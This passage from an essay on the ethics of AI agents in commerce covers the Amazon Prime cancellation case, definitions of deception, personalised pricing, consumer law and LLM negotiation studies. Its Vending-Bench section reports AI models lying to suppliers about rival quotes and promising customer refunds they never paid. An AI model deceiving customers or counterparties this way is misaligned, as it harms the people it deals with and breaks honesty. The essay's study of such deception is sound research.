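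The enrolment process was deceptive rather than coercive. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), a trade publication, regulators said that Amazon had buried the price, the billing frequency and the automatic renewal during enrolment. People who joined without realising it could still have declined, but they held a false belief about what they were clicking on. Amazon also labelled one of the buttons for declining "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The button worked, so shoppers could still decline. Its wording was a nudge because it made refusal feel like a loss, and it was also deceptive to the extent that it misled shoppers about what they were refusing.

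Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The FTC's 2023 complaint listed four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process, whereas joining took one or two clicks. Members had to get through those pages before they could leave, just as users of a recommender have to sit through the promotional video. Because the pages were a condition on the option to leave, they were coercion in the 2018 sense.

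However, the conditions alone can hardly explain why people stayed. Suppose Prime costs a member $15 a month and is worth $5 to them. Cancelling would save them $120 a year, so staying would be the better choice only if they would pay more than $120 to avoid the time and trouble of getting through the pages. A member who understood this would cancel. The process could keep people only if they misjudged the effort, put off cancelling, got lost or thought they had already finished. Those are effects of nudging and deception, and the FTC accordingly called the process confusing as well as time-consuming.

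Amazon's obstruction was wrong and probably profitable, but it was not coercion in Wertheimer's sense. Members were entitled to an easy way to cancel, because the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, one of the two laws in the case, requires a simple way to stop recurring charges. Amazon therefore left them worse off than they had a right to be. But they still had a reasonable alternative to staying, since they could cancel in six clicks.

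None of the FTC's claims depended on proving coercion. The Act also requires clear disclosure of the terms and informed consent to the charges, and the other law, the FTC Act, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Eight days before the settlement, the court had rejected Amazon's request for judgment without a trial, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). It had also found that Amazon broke the Act by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon maintained that it had "always followed the law", according to Smith's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (2025).

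Under the settlement, cancelling "must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming", as quoted in FOX 13's *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*. That standard covers both the conditions attached to cancelling and confusion about how to do it. Amazon had already agreed in 2022, after complaints from consumer groups, to let EU members cancel in two clicks.

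## Deception by creating false beliefs

A deceived user can reason correctly and still choose badly because they start from false beliefs. Burr and colleagues' examples include clickbait, pop-ups that warn of a virus threat, and adverts for a useful program that deliver malware instead.

Suppose a user loses 1 unit of utility from the time it takes to read an article and gains 5 if it contains what they want. They should click if they think the chance of that is above 20%. If a clickbait headline raises their estimate to 80%, they expect a utility of 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 from clicking. If the true chance is 5%, the actual expected utility is 0.05 × 5 − 1 = −0.75, but the agent still gets the click.

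Invented scarcity changes a different belief, the user's estimate of how soon an offer will disappear. Someone who has found a hotel room might expect to gain £12 by spending another evening comparing prices, but would lose £40 if the room sold first. Waiting makes sense if the chance of losing the room is below 30%. If the real chance is 5%, waiting is worth £12 − (5% × £40) = £10. A false message that only one room is left might raise the user's estimate to 50%. Waiting then appears to be worth £12 − (50% × £40) = −£8, so the user books at once.

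*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) examined about 11,000 shopping sites and found deceptive practices on 183 of them. Some countdown timers restarted when the page reloaded, or ran out without any change to the offer. Other sites displayed fake stock figures generated by their code.

An agent can also make false claims about what a service has done. A comparison site might claim to have searched every airline, or a shop's chatbot might tell a customer that a refund is on its way.

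Some false claims are much easier for users to detect than others, and an agent loses less trust when its claim is hard to check. Clickbait readers know within seconds that they were misled and may trust the next headline less. A guest who has booked the hotel room never learns whether someone else would have taken it. Someone whose security program reports that it has removed a virus may have no way to check. Economists call services like this credence goods, because buyers have to take the seller's word even after they have paid.

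### Lies, misleading truths and silence

Philosophers usually define lying as stating something one believes to be false, intending the hearer to believe it. Deception does not require a false statement, but it has to succeed, so a lie that nobody believes is still a lie but not a deception.

True statements can deceive too. A hotel site may truthfully report that other people are looking at the same hotel when those people want different dates. In 2019 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority obtained commitments from six booking sites, including Expedia and Booking.com, to make this clear. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers et al., 2017) found that negotiators who misled with true statements thought this more ethical than lying, but counterparts who found out judged it about as harshly as a lie. A user misled by a true statement is as wrong as one who was lied to, so a deployer who only checks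 each sentence for accuracy will miss much of the deception.

Omission is harder to judge, because any agent leaves out nearly everything it could mention. Silence creates a false belief only if the user infers something from it. A page that advertises a room for £90 and leaves out a compulsory £25 cleaning fee is misleading, because people expect a price to be the full price, but a page that doesn't mention a nicer hotel nearby usually isn't. Omission, like coercion, therefore has to be judged against a baseline, in this case what the user can reasonably expect to be told. Most people would expect to be told that a sponsor had paid for a recommendation.

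Withholding information can deceive users because people are less suspicious of missing information than a perfectly rational user would be. A rational user would assume that a restaurant that hides its hygiene rating has a bad one, so every restaurant except the worst would gain by displaying its rating. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, one player knew a number and could reveal or withhold it, and another had to guess it. The first player tended to withhold low numbers, and the second guessed too high when the number was withheld.

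### Whether deception needs intention

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, start from a traditional definition set out by the philosopher James Mahon, in which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Under this definition, a clerk who hands out an old timetable, believing it is current, misleads travellers but does not deceive them.

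Functional definitions classify behaviour as deceptive by what it achieves rather than by the intention behind it. *AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues (2024), defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *Deception: A Functional Account* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2018) starts from biology and requires that the deceptive state have the function of misinforming, meaning roughly that it exists because misinforming others has worked in the past. On such a view, a moth with markings like an owl's eyes can deceive a bird without intending to.

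Francis Ward and co-authors (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, kept intention but defined it through behaviour, so that nobody has to look inside the program. As Sahbane and colleagues restate the account, an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about φ.
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. The test for intention is also counterfactual. Roughly, an agent S intends an outcome if S would have been willing to act differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

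One example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller either defends or retreats. The target sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 for avoiding an attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

A weak signaller gets 1 if it honestly retreats, because the target then attacks, and 2 if it defends, because the target then takes it to be strong. The target still does best to trust the signal, since nine in ten defenders are strong. When the signaller is weak, all three conditions hold. The target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller intends to prevent the attack, because a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 if the target were never going to attack. The signaller also defends whether it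 is strong or weak, so its behaviour does not depend on being strong, and by this definition it does not believe that it is strong.

Suppose a recommender shows whichever headline gets the most clicks, and its model contains click probabilities but no information about the articles' content. It can then put a headline promising a cure for insomnia above an article about pillows.

The reader has a false belief, since they would have scrolled past if they had known about the pillows. The program intends the click, because it would have no reason to prefer this headline if the reader were certain to click anyway. It does not believe that the article contains a cure, because it would show the same headline either way. Under Ward's account, the program is therefore a deceiver, even though it has no concept of truth.

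Unlike Ward's definition, the traditional definition does not count the program as deceptive. It requires an intention to cause a false belief, and the program would gain just as much from a click by a well-informed reader. Ward's first condition requires only an intention to cause a decision. The program's output is closer to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech by someone who does not care whether it is true.

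On a functional definition, whether the program deceives users depends on why they click the headline. The deployer could test this by showing some users an accurate summary next to it. If the click rate falls from 5% to 1%, the headline gets most of its clicks by misleading people, and the program keeps showing it for that reason. If the rate barely changes, the false promise has little effect on clicks.

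For recommenders, the functional definition is the most useful of the three because it identifies what harms the user and anyone with access to the data can apply it. It does not settle who is to blame, which may still depend heavily on intention.

Ward's account has a different advantage in that a program can use it to test for deception. Sahbane and colleagues trained agents on the war game in two ways. One method removed the signaller's influence on the target's decision during training. The other, called shielding, tested each improved policy and rejected the deceptive ones. Both produced honest signallers. In a second game, the agent could earn rewards only by influencing the target's guess at a number, and could sometimes gain more from a wrong guess than a right one. The first method removed this influence, so the agent learned nothing, while shielding taught it to report honestly.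 However, the check went through every possible situation and needed someone to specify φ in advance, which is easy in a toy game but would be very hard for millions of headlines.

### Simulated businesses that deceived for profit

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so they leave better evidence of intention than a click-maximiser does. Some of the clearest cases come from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model sets prices, orders stock, negotiates with suppliers and handles customers' demands for refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the money left at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

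TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, finished with $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. When a customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, Claude agreed but did not pay. In messages quoted by the business magazine Inc., it also told a supplier that other distributors were offering crisps at about $0.50 to $0.80 a packet. Andon Labs found that Claude had invented those offers.

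The promise of a refund that was never paid was a false claim about what the service would do, and such a promise can save money if the customer stops asking. The invented quotes were also meant to save money, but they deceived a supplier rather than a customer. Neither looks like an innocent mistake, though a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes its behaviour.

Later models varied widely in how they handled refunds. In a competitive version of the simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items. Opus 4.7 paid none, while GPT-5.5 paid them all. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers just $8.54 across six competitive runs. These figures measure stinginess better than deception, because a seller who openly refuses a refund may be breaking the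 law but isn't deceiving anyone about the refusal.

Deception did not reliably pay, either. In the competitive version, GPT-5.5 earned more than Opus 4.7 while citing real prices to suppliers. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor was quoting less, yet finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs had found no deception by Opus 4.8, but the model did much worse than earlier Claude models when it ran the business alone. Honesty was probably not the main reason, since *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine mostly empty.

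Such models may deceive real customers less often than simulated ones. Their instructions in the simulation were to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and some models recognised that nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But Opus 4.6, which Anthropic trained to be honest and judged to be well aligned overall (*System Card*, 2026), still used deception when strongly instructed to make money.

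*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* describes another experiment, on credence goods, in which language models played both the experts, who know which treatment a customer needs, and the customers, who do not. Economic theory suggests that customers can protect themselves by comparing the expert's profit on each treatment. Suppose a minor repair costs the expert £20 and sells for £50, while a major one costs £60 and sells for £120. The expert earns £30 more by recommending the major repair, so a careful customer would be suspicious. If the major repair sold for £90, the expert would earn the same from both and have no reason to lie.

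*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 agents did not follow this logic. The experts did not use profit margins to signal honesty, and the customers looked mostly at the price. When the same parties traded repeatedly, experts lowered their prices, customers entered the market, and fraud was widespread. Giving the experts a concern for customers' interests reduced the dishonesty but did not improve their pricing. People who let an agent shop for them may therefore be easy to deceive through that agent, even if they would have been suspicious when shopping themselves.

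### American and European rules on misleading consumers

Consumer law on both sides of the Atlantic mostly avoids the question of intention. In the United States, the FTC's policy statement of 1983 treats a practice as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.
2. It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
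3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about a product.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was misled. If the company targets a particular group, such as children, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would react. Under the policy statement, accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. An agent that sells products through clickbait therefore cannot rely on accurate information on the linked page to correct a false headline.

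Half-truths count as deceptive under this test, but complete silence on a subject usually does not. In its 1984 *International Harvester* decision, the FTC found that a manufacturer's failure to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors was unfair but not deceptive. It reasoned that people may hold false beliefs about a product for many reasons, and that the seller has not caused all of those beliefs.

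The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, whose rules on aggressive practices apply to pressure, also prohibits misleading actions and omissions. An action is misleading if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the information is correct. An omission is misleading if it leaves out, hides or obscures material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. Either must also be likely to change the consumer's decision about a transaction, as must an aggressive practice. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, such decisions include clicking on a link or continuing to scroll through a feed.

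The Court of Justice confirmed in 2013 that a careful trader can still break the rule on misleading actions. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel*, an Austrian travel agency had advertised that certain hotels were available only through it on particular dates. Its contracts with the hotels guaranteed this, and it had checked with them, but they still let rooms to a competitor. The claim was misleading because it was false and likely to affect customers' decisions, however careful the agency had been.

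The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. This covers many fake countdown timers, although the words "in order to" make purpose part of the test. If a learning agent settled on the timer by trial and error, a regulator could still use the directive's general rule, which does not mention purpose. The EU's AI Act adds a narrower ban on some deceptive techniques that cause significant harm.

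### Who answers for a falsehood nobody planned

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot told him he could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of his ticket being issued, even if he had already travelled. He bought full-price tickets on that basis. Air Canada then refused the reduction because its policy did not allow claims after travel. A page linked from the chatbot's answer stated the policy correctly.

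Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the company was responsible for all the information there, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

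Nobody had planned this falsehood, so it was not deception on the traditional definition. It also looks like an error on the functional definition, because there was no sign that it came from an attempt to sell more tickets. Moffatt still acted on a false belief and lost money. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and its reasoning required a failure to take reasonable care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have a defence to a negligence claim, but it would not have that defence under the European directive.

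In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that software can be a moral agent if it interacts with its environment, changes its state without direct outside control, can alter the rules by which its state changes, and can act in ways that cause moral good or evil. Burr and colleagues explain that such software is accountable without being responsible. People can censure it by modifying, withdrawing or deleting it, but it does not deserve reward or punishment. It needs no mental states to be accountable.

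The proposal to call software agents accountable suits organisations where harm arises from many small decisions and no single person is at fault. A click-maximiser that has learned to mislead users should be modified or withdrawn, even if every engineer who worked on it acted reasonably. Calling it accountable focuses attention on fixing the system instead of searching for a culprit who might not exist.

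Burr and colleagues set out some objections to counting a recommender as a moral agent. Arguably, a moral agent must also be morally responsible. A guide dog interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own and learns, but few people would consider it a moral agent. Many philosophers also hold that a moral agent must be something that others can wrong, and a dog fits that description more plausibly than a recommender does.

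Laitinen and Sahlgren reach much the same practical result without treating software as a moral agent. In their view, AI systems cannot have duties, but there are norms about how such systems ought to be. If a chatbot ought to give accurate information, its designers and users have duties to make it do so. This seems the better account because it explains why a faulty system needs correcting and assigns the duty to people who can act on it.

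Air Canada's defence shows how readily a company might try to use the idea of accountable software to escape liability, although Floridi and Sanders did not argue that such software relieves its deployer of liability. Modifying or deleting the chatbot could have protected later customers, but Moffatt could be compensated only if someone with money was held responsible for what it had told him.

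## Trading for mutual gain

A user can know everything about a trade and still accept it. To offer such a trade, the agent needs a good estimate of what the user wants. In the expected-utility formula, this estimate is part of the agent's P because it helps predict what the user will do. It does not change the agent's U, which represents the agent's own goal.

Suppose a video service's agent estimates that a free documentary is worth 7 to a user and that a rented film is worth 6 after its fee. The documentary earns the service £0.02 in advertising if the user watches it, and the rental earns £1. A friend with the same estimates would suggest the documentary. If there is a 90% chance that the user would watch the documentary, the agent expects £0.018 from it, so it will promote the rental whenever the chance of a sale is above 1.8%. A more accurate model of the user would improve the agent's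 predictions, but would not by itself give the agent a reason to prefer the documentary.

### How the agent learns what a user wants

An agent, like the hotel site described earlier, can ask users what they want, observe what they do, or rely on its designers' assumptions. Asking gets the most direct answer, but a buyer who reveals the most they would pay weakens their bargaining position.

An agent can observe signals that users don't know they are giving. Burr and colleagues cite a study in which software judged from people's faces whether they liked what they were watching. But a click shows only that something was rewarding enough to click on, not why. The agent can also rely on assumptions as early as a user's first visit, but these fail for anyone unusual, such as a traveller who would gladly pay more to avoid a night flight.

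An agent can also compare users with one another, perhaps grouping them by age, income, location, past purchases, personality or mood. Past purchases seem to be by far the best guide for setting prices. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal found in *Optimal Price Targeting* that purchase histories improved price targeting far more than demographic data did.

Collaborative filtering, a common way to make recommendations, compares users directly. It predicts how much someone will like an item from the reactions of people with similar tastes. Here four users have rated films from 1 to 5, and Ana has not seen film 4:

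| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dev | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The agent first measures how much Ana's ratings differ from those of each of the other users on the three films they have all seen. She and Ben differ by 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.33. The average difference is 0.67 with Dev and 3.33 with Chloe. The agent then averages the ratings that her two nearest neighbours, Ben and Dev, gave film 4, and predicts that Ana would rate it 4.5. A simple average of all three ratings would be only 3.3, because Chloe disliked the film.

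The agent needs no information about the films themselves, but it needs some ratings from Ana, so it cannot do this for a new user. It also cannot recommend a film that nobody has rated. Content-based filtering can recommend such a film because it compares the items themselves, for example by genre or by the words in a text, and recommends more of what the user already likes.

### Dividing the gain

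Suppose a listener browsing alone would spend 4 in time and effort to find an album worth 6 to them, a net gain of 2. A recommender finds them an album worth 8 for an effort of 1, a net gain of 7. The recommender therefore adds 5, of which 2 comes from the better match and 3 from the shorter search.

The deployer can charge for this through a fee, adverts or a demand for data, and the listener still benefits if their loss from the charge is less than 5. The listener keeps most of the gain at a charge of 1 and almost none at 4.90, but both are trades in the 2018 framework, which requires only that each side benefits. A rival service would limit the charge, while an agent that knows exactly how much the listener gains can set its charge just below that amount.

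Personalised pricing applies this knowledge to each buyer separately. Suppose one buyer values a product at 60 and another values it at 100. A seller that knows this can charge them 59 and 99. Both gain 1 by buying, and the seller takes nearly everything else. How this compares with a single price for everyone depends on what the product costs to make:

| Cost per item | Seller's policy | Buyer at 60 gains | Buyer at 100 gains | Seller gains |
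|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Best single price, 59 | 1 | 41 | 98 |
| 10 | Personal prices, 59 and 99 | 1 | 1 | 138 |
| 30 | Best single price, 99 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| 30 | Personal prices, 59 and 99 | 1 | 1 | 98 |

At a cost of 10, personal prices only move 40 from the buyer who values the product more to the seller. At a cost of 30, the best single price would exclude the buyer who values it less, so personal prices produce an extra sale and make nobody worse off. Every purchase in the table is a trade compared with leaving the shop. Compared with a single price, the move to personal prices is a trade when the cost is 30, but it makes one buyer worse off when the cost is 10.

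Economists dispute how much the newly included buyer gains. Gavin Sicard and Hal Singer argued that a shopper who can now afford eggs is no better off if the price equals the most they would pay. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, replied that this assumes a seller with unrestrained monopoly power and the ability to read minds. Real sellers do make errors, which leave buyers with more than the 1 in the example. But better data reduces these errors, and the reply is weakest where the seller has few rivals.

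### Whether a deal can benefit both sides and still be wrong

The buyer who paid 99 agreed to the price, and nobody lied to them or took away an option. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer held that one person exploits another by taking unfair advantage of them, and that this can happen in deals like this, which both sides accept and gain from. A tow-truck driver who charges a stranded motorist $1,000 in a blizzard has helped the motorist, but may also have exploited them.

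Wertheimer proposed judging whether a price is unfair by comparing it with the price in a competitive market, where no seller can take special advantage of one buyer's desperation or poor judgment. He did not judge unfairness by who gains more, since the motorist may gain far more than the driver if the tow could save their life. By his test, the fact that the seller took 138 out of a total gain of 140 is not enough to show that the trade was unfair. The stronger complaint is that competition would have pushed the price down towards the cost of 10, and that the buyer paid 99 only because the seller knew they would. The test is harder to apply to films or software, where an extra copy costs almost nothing but someone has to pay for making the first one.

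The philosopher Matt Zwolinski defends many such deals. *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) concerns sellers who raise their prices after a disaster, and part of his case uses what Wertheimer had called the non-worseness claim. In outline, the argument runs:

1. The seller would do nothing wrong by refusing to deal with the buyer at all.
2. The buyer agrees to the deal and is better off with it than without it.
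3. The deal harms nobody else.
4. The deal therefore cannot be morally worse than no deal, so it is not wrong.

Someone who drives a truckload of generators to a flooded town and sells them for double the usual price helps its residents more than people who stay at home. Yet hardly anyone criticises people for staying at home.

The conclusion may not follow, because being free to refuse a deal does not make every version of the deal acceptable. An employer need not hire anyone, but an employer who does hire may not pay women less than men for the same work, even if the women would rather have the job than not.

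The second premise is also less secure for a shopping agent than for the generator seller. People in a flooded town know that the price is high and that they have nowhere else to go, but a shopping agent's user may not know that the price is high or whether they could buy elsewhere. Suppose a rival sells the same product for 70, and the buyer who values it at 100 would have found that offer with search effort equivalent to 5. They would have gained 25 without the agent but gain only 1 by buying from it at 99, so the deal leaves them worse off than no deal. Zwolinski also argues that high prices after a disaster attract more supplies, but other suppliers can't respond to a price that only one person sees.

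How much the seller knows, and what it knows, affects both arguments. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Hedges (2026) described how companies turn consumer profiles into "signals" of a person's urgency, brand loyalty and willingness to pay, and sell these signals to retailers. Hedges argued that consumers need to compare prices and switch for a market to work well, and that this kind of pricing is inherently opaque. Charging a devoted fan more seems less unfair than charging more to someone in trouble. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) recounts a whistleblower's report, cited by the New York City Council, that a ride-sharing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. Charging more for that reason takes advantage of a special vulnerability, as the tow-truck driver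 did. Smalley notes, however, that public evidence of personalised pricing is limited.

### Personalised prices in practice

The best evidence on how the gains are divided comes from two field experiments in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2017). The first randomly varied a large digital firm's prices to train a model of demand, and the second tested the model's predictions. The firm had been charging too little, and the most profitable single price would have raised its profits by 55%. Compared with that price, personalized prices would have raised profits by another 19% and cut consumer surplus, the value that buyers receive beyond what they pay, by 23%, although more than 60% of customers would have paid less.

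A simulation of grocery shopping found a similar pattern. *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a manuscript by Isis Durrmeyer, Jean-François Fournel and Mario Samano, who used 2018 records of 20,748 loyalty-card holders at one American supermarket. Personalized prices based on a year of purchases would raise profits by 7.1% across the 24 product categories studied. They would leave 84.1% of shoppers better off, but shoppers as a whole would lose. For example, this would happen if 84 people each saved £1 while 16 each paid £6 more, a combined loss of £12. The model leaves out competition between supermarkets, so it probably overstates how far a shop could raise anyone's price.

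It is harder to establish whether shops already do this. In September 2025, volunteers in five tests put the same 18 to 20 items into their carts on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform, at the same time and from the same store. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), which analysed 193 usable submissions from 437 participants, found that 74% of items had more than one price. The highest price for those items averaged 13% above the lowest. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of the shoppers and $4.89 for 62%.

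These prices varied between people, but there is no evidence that Instacart based them on who the people were. The researchers found no meaningful link with age, race, gender, income or previous use of the platform. Instacart told them that it assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data, although brands that advertised with it might use behavioural data to decide on discounts. The tests were therefore closer to the A/B tests that agents use to learn about users than to personalised pricing. Groundwork Collaborative's estimate of a $1,200 annual difference for a family of four compares a household that keeps getting high prices with one that keeps getting low ones. Such consistently high or low prices are unlikely if each short test assigns people afresh.

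Some differences did not affect what people paid. All shoppers at one Washington store could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. If any of those original prices was fictitious, the offer was a deception as well as a trade. Instacart ended the programme that December (Fortune, 2025).

### When AI agents bargain for both sides

A buyer could respond to a well-informed seller by sending an agent of their own. How they divide the gain then depends partly on whose agent bargains better.

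In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate over real electronic devices, vehicles and houses. They gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller an estimated wholesale cost and only the buyer its budget. When weaker models bought from DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, they paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from itself. When they sold to it, they received 7% to 14% less.

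Many buyer agents also revealed their budgets early, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then based their offers on the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Even without this mistake, buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. The models are now old, and newer ones may be better at keeping budgets private. But a seller that learns a buyer's budget in conversation can still personalise the price without buying data.

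People may not notice that their agent has done badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then bargained for them without further human involvement. In the run whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

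Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. Some of them may have done so because they liked the items better, and the volunteers were colleagues trading small possessions. But someone who sees only their own deal has little to compare it with, like a shopper who sees only a personal price.

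A more capable model does not guarantee its user a larger share of the gain from a trade. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew the likely demand. More capable models created more total value. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, and the strongest group never did. But the split of the gain depended more on which company made the model than on its capability. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers took an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models.

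Some instructions also mattered. Each side's prompt specified its patience as a numerical discount on later agreements, and this patience explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment produced by design. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic accounted for the asking price. A discount on later agreements changes what an agent should accept, while an instruction to be aggressive may change little except the agent's tone.

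Tone can still influence the other side. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models and found that every one got less of the gain when its counterpart gave informative cues in conversation. Warmth led the models to concede too much, and pressure made their behaviour brittle. A seller's agent could therefore take more of the gain without changing its goods or lying about them, but it would then be exploiting a weakness in the buyer's agent as well as trading.

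### From disclosure to bans

The law lets buyers and sellers set most prices themselves. Courts have no agreed measure of a fair price for most goods, and banning deals that benefit both sides can hurt the buyers the ban was meant to protect. In the example with a cost of 30, a ban on personal prices would leave the buyer who values the product at 60 with nothing. Wertheimer likewise distinguished whether exploitation is wrong from whether the state should prohibit it.

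A duty to disclose interferes less, and it addresses the weak premise in Zwolinski's argument. Someone who learns that a price of 99 is personal has a reason to look for the rival's offer of 70. Since May 2022, the EU's amended Consumer Rights Directive has required online traders to tell consumers before they buy if automated decision-making has personalised the price. The duty does not cover prices that only follow general demand, and traders do not have to reveal what data they used or whether the consumer is paying more or less than others.

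New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 requires a blunter notice: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Groundwork Collaborative objects that the notice leaves out which data the company used, whether the price went up or down, and what people can do about it. The notice might also lead shops to stop setting personal prices, which would help buyers who had been paying more and hurt those who had been paying less.

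The FTC has studied what it calls "surveillance pricing" since 2024, when it ordered eight companies to provide information. Its preliminary findings in January 2025 described how retailers used outside firms to tailor online prices to shoppers' locations, browsing histories and abandoned carts (Durbin, 2026, *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing*). One hypothetical example was a new parent who sees more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of search results. The shop in that example is nudging the parent rather than offering a personal price, because it changes which thermometers appear first and leaves their prices the same.

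In August 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that would require companies to disclose clearly that they personalise prices and what types of data they use. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reasoned that people who see a listed price expect everyone else to see the same one. On that view, a company that doesn't disclose a personalised price misleads its customers, and the FTC can treat this as deception without having to show that the price itself was unfair. Ferguson acknowledged that the FTC has no legal authority to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. In October the agency ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

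Some American states and cities have gone further than requiring disclosure. In July 2026, New Jersey banned surveillance pricing and stopped shops from introducing new electronic shelf labels for a year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). Smalley reports similar bans in Connecticut, Maryland and Seattle. New York's legislature passed one in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. The New York City Council approved its own bill on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, with fines of up to $1,000 for each violation.

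These bans have to deal with discounts, because a discount offered to one buyer is a personal price. WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) defines personalised pricing to include special offers and promotions based on an individual's data. The New York City bill exempts genuine discounts and rewards, including loyalty programmes, if they are "legitimate and transparent". A seller could list the product at 99 for everyone and send a voucher for 40 to the buyer who values it at 60. The two buyers would then pay 59 and 99, as before, so the effect of the ban will depend heavily on how regulators interpret that exemption.

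## Nudging through mental shortcuts

The parent in the FTC's example can scroll down to cheaper thermometers, but the order in which the page lists them may still determine which one they buy. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this kind of influence in their book *Nudge* (2008). They used the term "choice architecture" for the setting in which people choose, such as the layout of a form or a shelf. A nudge is any feature of that setting that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". It must also be easy and cheap to avoid.

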